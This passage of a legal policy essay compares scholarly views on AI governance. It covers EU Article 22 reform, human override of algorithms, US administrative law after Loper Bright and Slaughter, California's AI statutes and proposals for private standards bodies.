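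In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would list the circumstances in which companies may make automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to face them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The permitted circumstances would be much the same as the current exceptions, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Today a rejected loan applicant can argue that the lender had no need to automate the decision because a loan officer could have reviewed her application, but the amendment would defeat that argument.

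The proposal has met resistance from the EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council. EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council agreed its formal position on October 21, 2026, and White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has a position too. Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that Parliament still had none a few days later. The existing Article 22 remains in force, and the final text could still differ from the early compromise.

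### Rules, standards and human override

Kaminski wanted a human to be available to reconsider an automated decision. Fagan and Levmore (2019) asked when the human was likely to do better than the machine. In their abstract, they make the argument in terms of rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves a judgment for later.

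Lawmakers use standards partly because they cannot foresee every situation. Machine learning seems to reduce this problem, since a program that had studied millions of car trips could set a different speed limit for every road, hour and type of weather. Many people therefore expected AI to replace standards with detailed rules. Fagan and Levmore agreed that rules would work better where measurement is straightforward and predictions are accurate. But they argued that a looser standard can be better when new variables appear and the past stops resembling the future. If driverless cars filled the roads, for example, data from the old trips might be a poor guide to safe speeds. They thought people should then overrule the machine, much as judges overrule outdated precedents. They applied this argument to bail, sentencing, and corporate and contract law.

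They also discussed cases in which the data mislead even though nothing has changed. A model may "overfit", meaning it learns accidental features of its training data, or it may lack an important variable. A missing variable can produce a reversal paradox, also called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The following invented figures show how many people reoffended after a court released them, with or without supervision.

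| | Supervised release | Unsupervised release |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| High risk | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Everyone | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

Supervised people reoffended less often in both groups but more often overall, because the judges mostly supervised high-risk people, who were more likely to reoffend anyway. A program given only the bottom row might recommend ending supervision. A fairer comparison applies each group's rates to all 1,000 people, half of whom are low risk, as if everyone or no one were supervised. If everyone were supervised, 25 low-risk and 150 high-risk people would reoffend, or 17.5% of the total. If no one were, 50 and 200 would, or 25%.

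Even this calculation assumes that risk is the only relevant difference between the people judges supervised and those they did not. If judges also tended to supervise people without jobs, dividing the figures by employment could change the answer again. Interpreting the figures therefore requires knowing how the judges made their choices, which the table doesn't show.

The paradox is a good argument for understanding where data come from, but a weaker one for judicial discretion. An experienced judge who noticed that supervised people kept returning to court could make the same mistake as the program, and a statistician could correct both. The paradox is also less of a problem for a simple forecast of who will reoffend than for a claim about what supervision would change.

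### Has AI outperformed humans in law?

Fagan and Levmore doubted that AI would do better than people in law, because the field has few very large data sets. This doubt has not held up well for legal reasoning. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 federal judges. They reported in 2025 that the model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done the opposite. In a 2026 study based on a different experiment with judges, they found that GPT-5, unlike the judges, reached the legally correct result every time. The testing company Vals AI reported in October 2025 that all the AI products it tested, including ChatGPT, scored higher overall than a group of lawyers on research tasks.

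Fagan and Levmore were considering models that learn from records of similar cases, which may be few. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of general writing, including statutes and court opinions, so they do not need thousands of examples of each legal question. The shortage of data was a much smaller obstacle than it appeared in 2019.

Their doubt is more justified for predictions about people. A bail model trained under one set of release policies may go wrong when a legislature changes them, even if another model reads the new statute well. But a judge's experience goes out of date too. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and reported in 2023 that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the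 algorithm lacked. So a human and an AI together can beat the AI alone, as Fagan and Levmore said, but a right to human review doesn't guarantee a more accurate decision.

The experiments with judges also do not settle what good judging is. Sympathy does not sway GPT-4o's decisions, which is an advantage if the law is a strict rule, but a standard may exist so that a judge can respond to the person in court. Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can sound like a judge and summarize the evidence like one, but questions whether people should let it judge them. Higher test scores do not resolve this concern, which is close to Kaminski's justificatory concern.

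### Avery on prosecutors' data

In *An Uneasy Dance with Data*, a short Postscript essay, Avery was less trusting of human discretion. About 95% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, in which the defendant typically admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence. Prosecutors largely control these deals, and Avery cited research showing that they were less likely to offer them to black defendants. He blamed this partly on prosecutors making rushed decisions with little basis for comparison, which leaves them to rely on their own limited experience and on stereotypes.

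Prosecution is one area of law with large data sets, because prosecutors' offices have hundreds of thousands of closed case files. Avery proposed training a model on those files. The model would use the arresting officer's report and suggested charges to estimate how a case would end if the prosecutor ignored the defendant's race. The prosecutor would use that estimate as a starting point.

An ordinary predictive model would copy the bias in the old files, because predicting biased decisions accurately requires it. Avery and his colleagues therefore built what he called "suggestive" models, which give up some accuracy to remove bias. In one method he described, the model uses race during training to identify and correct for race's influence, but doesn't use it when assessing a new case.

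Nobody has observed the race-neutral outcomes the model is supposed to estimate, so its designers must decide which differences between defendants are legitimate. Those decisions are policy choices of the kind Solow-Niederman described, and they are complicated by the fact that a police report may already reflect whom the officer chose to stop. But prosecutors already make similar choices case by case, usually without recording their reasons, and a model would at least let outsiders examine the choices. Avery also suggested using such models to discover which facts had influenced prosecutors' past decisions, which could help even an office that never let software recommend a plea.

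## Where the articles disagree, how they are cited and what later US law shows

Kaminski and Solow-Niederman wrote about different problems, and neither article is a reply to the other. Kaminski was thinking of a person whom a company has turned down, and Solow-Niederman of an industry that was outgrowing the government. But a legislature with limited time would get conflicting advice from them on whether it can treat companies as partners and still hold them to account, and on whether it should act first on data or on decisions about people.

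### Companies as partners in regulation

Both authors knew that companies could exploit a partnership with regulators. Kaminski wanted more people to watch these partnerships, while Solow-Niederman wanted to strengthen the government first.

The best evidence would come from regulators' files. It would support Kaminski's argument if companies often changed or dropped risky plans after assessing them, and did so more often where outsiders could read the assessments. It would support Solow-Niederman's if companies almost always endorsed their existing plans in the assessments and regulators rarely objected.

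The closest thing to a test is Bronstein's (2022) comparison of South Africa's data protection act with the GDPR, in *Prioritising Command-and-Control Over Collaborative Governance*. The act rests on the same principles as the GDPR but leaves out impact assessments and voluntary certification. Instead, companies must often get the regulator's approval before they process data. Bronstein expects these applications to overwhelm a small agency. She also points out that the agency is at a disadvantage when it challenges a company, because the act rarely requires companies to keep records of what they did.

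This supports Kaminski on how to design a law, but Bronstein compares legal texts and predicts the results without measuring whether people's data are safer in Europe. She also gives Solow-Niederman some support. She says the threat of enormous fines is among the main reasons European organizations are careful, and she cites research showing that big businesses have used their role as regulatory partners to influence how judges read the law.

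### Data first or decisions first

The second disagreement is about priorities, because Solow-Niederman never proposed ignoring what algorithms produce, and Kaminski's model, the GDPR, is itself a data law. One way to test the two positions is to ask which kind of rule would have prevented known harms.

Clearview's face database supports the case for data rules, because people cannot contest an identification they never hear about. The Upstart test does too, since a ban on using an applicant's college would have removed the price difference. But an applicant whose file contains the wrong test score needs a right to correct it, even if the law carefully limits data collection. Neither approach would have kept emergency braking enabled in Uber's test car. Each article uses examples that suit its own remedies, so a systematic count of such cases would be better evidence.

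The order may also matter less than it seems, because a regulator can enforce a data rule after a product exists. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. This weakens the argument that data rules will be too late unless they come first, although deleting a model does not undo what people have already done with it.

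### How later writers use the articles

The University of Colorado, where Kaminski teaches, listed 96 citations of *Binary Governance* in March 2026. On SSRN, a website where scholars post their papers, the article had 2,303 downloads and 12,498 views by July 2026. Solow-Niederman's article had 563 downloads and 5,064 views in June. Kaminski's article was posted eight months earlier, but that explains little of the fourfold difference in downloads. It also had an obvious audience, since every company with European customers had just had to learn the GDPR. Downloads do not show that anyone agreed with an article or even read it.

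Bronstein repeatedly cites Kaminski on what collaborative governance means and how the GDPR uses it, and she bases her criticism of the South African act on that account.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, use Kaminski's work much more narrowly, citing her and other scholars for the view that the GDPR must be read together with its recitals and official guidance. They put far less weight on individual rights than she does. They argue that an institution is accountable only if it must justify its choices to someone who can punish it for a bad answer. A king who rules more gently because he fears his subjects' anger is not accountable in this sense, because he owes them no explanation. They think an isolated applicant is poorly placed to demand an explanation from a lender, and that a regulator with enough information and power should do it instead. This is close to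 one half of Kaminski's proposal, but they don't cite her for it.

Lévesque's *Scoping AI Governance* (2021), a paper for a Canadian think tank, lists both articles in its bibliography. Its warning about shared regulation resembles Solow-Niederman's. *Scoping AI Governance* argues that if the public side contributes little, its presence only makes the companies' rules look legitimate, and the arrangement can speed up the capture it was supposed to prevent. Other works mention Solow-Niederman's article in passing on different subjects. One later paper lists it among works on whether government agencies may lawfully use AI themselves, which was not her main concern.

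Two web searches by title and citation found no court opinion, agency document or legislative report that cites either article. The searches did not cover the legal databases where such citations would be easiest to find, so some may exist.

### No federal AI agency

The United States still has no federal agency for AI in late 2026. The nearest thing to Calo's commission is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department that tests advanced models but has no power to regulate them.

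President Trump moved toward testing before release with a June 2026 executive order (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. But companies can decline, and officials cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026), which Tutt's proposed agency could have done.

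In July the administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with the industry's help, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that the plan had stalled. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

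### What the Supreme Court changed

The Supreme Court has meanwhile made it harder for existing agencies to fill the gap. Suppose the FTC decided that its power over "unfair" business practices covered training a model on scraped photographs. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept such a reading if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges may now find the reading persuasive, but they can reject it.

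*Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which hurts the strategy of applying old statutes to AI, sector by sector, more than it hurts the idea of a new agency. Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, for instance by telling it to define which models are "high-risk". A carefully written AI statute could therefore avoid much of the problem, but Congress would have to pass one first.

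Other decisions would affect a new agency too. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes them as parts of one trend:

- The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles an issue of great public importance.
- *Jarkesy* (2024) moved certain cases over civil penalties from agencies' own judges to juries in federal court.
- *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president.

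*Slaughter* is the most problematic decision for anyone who wants lasting AI governance, as Solow-Niederman did, because each new president could replace an AI agency's leaders. It also has a democratic benefit, since voters would know whom to blame. Caputo thinks the Court is right that government has become too hard to understand, but that it is responding by making agencies less capable just when they need to do more about the risks from advanced AI.

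Caputo's example of the burden agencies already face supports Solow-Niederman's point about speed. A recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, with 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction. Caputo proposes that agencies use AI to process such material, and that courts and the public use it to check the agencies' reasoning. Federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI. If his proposal works, it could narrow the gap in speed and expertise that worried Solow-Niederman in 2020, but it could also leave an agency dependent on tools from the companies it oversees.

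### California's training data law

Congress has been inactive, so California has become the main place to see the two articles' ideas in practice. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is the closest to Solow-Niederman's proposal. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

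The summaries are general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok was trained on her drawings. She might learn the name of a data set and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works.

Grok's developer, xAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continued. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold this refusal. According to Popular AI, that court heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. A ruling for California at this stage would not finally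 settle whether the law is constitutional.

AB 2013 is a modest test of data governance because it does not prohibit the use of any data. It might help a legislature decide what to prohibit later. But if requiring a short public summary can lead to a year of litigation, a rule limiting what data companies may collect would probably meet stronger opposition.

### California's rules on automated decisions

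California's privacy agency has adopted rules that pair individual rights with risk assessments, much as Kaminski recommended. The part on automated decisions applies when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with that part.

A business must tell people beforehand that it uses such software, and explain on request how the software reached a result. It must also let them opt out, unless it lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer that uses the software only to judge whether applicants can do the job need not offer an opt-out or an appeal, provided the software works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who suspects discrimination will find it hard to show that this exception does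 not apply.

The rules deal with nominal human involvement more directly than the GDPR's text. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply to a business whose manager approves every rejection without looking.

For the other half, the business must write an assessment that weighs the benefits of its plans against the risks to privacy. It sends the agency basic information about its assessments, and the agency can demand the full text. Consulting the people affected is optional, and the public does not get to read the result. Kaminski found the same flaw in the GDPR.

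The student whose loan application failed would gain little. The rules list lending, but the state's privacy statute exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender collects from an applicant. She can instead rely on federal law, which since the 1970s has required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. So American law already had part of what Europeans were debating in 2017, though not a right to have a human reconsider the decision.

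### Developers' own safety frameworks

SB 53, also in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it measures and reduces these risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn about dangers.

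This is a fairly pure form of collaborative governance. The companies know the most about their models, so they write the rules, and the state enforces them. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticize them, as Kaminski wanted.

But the state does not approve the frameworks or decide how much risk is too much. A company risks a penalty if it breaks a promise to stop a release at a certain danger level, but it risks very little if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Gillis and Simons note that GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. Solow-Niederman's worry about weak public partners applies fairly strongly here.

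The law should eventually produce evidence about the first disagreement. Partnership is working if the frameworks become more specific each year and companies delay releases because of them, but not if companies loosen them whenever a competitor gets ahead. The state's first annual summary of incident reports is due in 2027, so it is too early to tell.

### The 2026 case for private standards

Several writers now argue that private bodies should do more of the regulating. Mueller and Yoo observe that the qualities people want in a regulator conflict, since democratic procedures take time and the people who understand the technology best often have a financial interest in it. They therefore consider it unfair to compare private standards with a perfect government agency. They argue that standards bodies draw on better expertise, adapt faster and work more easily across borders than real agencies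 do. They have in mind organizations like those behind the USB-C connector, though some standards cover how a company manages its risks rather than how its products fit together.

They concede that such standards are voluntary, that industry may capture the process, and that the process may lack democratic legitimacy, but they think better design and government support can reduce these problems. They mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. They say less about the mixed systems that policymakers in Washington have been discussing, in which private experts write rules and a public body enforces or can overturn them.

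The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how this might work for AI, with independent technical organizations writing and updating the tests for models and the government as a backstop.

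The industry already has a voluntary association, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes every major American developer except xAI. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Adding these would help address the risk that a developer that slows down for safety loses customers to one that doesn't. Aram Gavoor's *Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests that the government apply less formal pressure by using its purchasing to reward companies that meet agreed benchmarks.

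### The reply

Critics answer that expertise does not give anyone the right to decide how much danger the public should accept. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* adds that voluntary schemes carry a political risk because they can make binding laws seem unnecessary, so companies look accountable when they are not.

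Agency supervision is only a partial answer. Hammond's *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (2016) argued that self-regulatory organizations make binding rules without the participation, deliberation and openness expected of agencies under administrative law. Double deference arises when an agency defers to the private body and a court then defers to the agency. *Loper Bright* reduces courts' deference to agencies on questions of law, but judges still give agencies considerable leeway on technical facts, which would matter most for AI.

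FINRA has had to accept closer supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, and FINRA changed its rules. A district court rejected a broader challenge in April 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* supports the idea and concludes that government review prevents private expertise from becoming "private government". It recommends that any compulsory AI body expire after five years unless the body has proved its worth.

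That would meet part of the democratic objection if the reviewers were independent and competent. But as another Lawfare article observes, after *Slaughter* the supervisor's attitude will depend on which party is in power, wherever Congress places the supervisor. The article describes the makeup of the governing board as perhaps the most important choice. If the largest developers choose most of the board's members, the public will depend heavily on a supervisor that could change direction after any presidential election.

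These proposals also focus on the most capable models, so even a well-run body of this kind would do little for someone denied a job or a loan by an ordinary scoring program.
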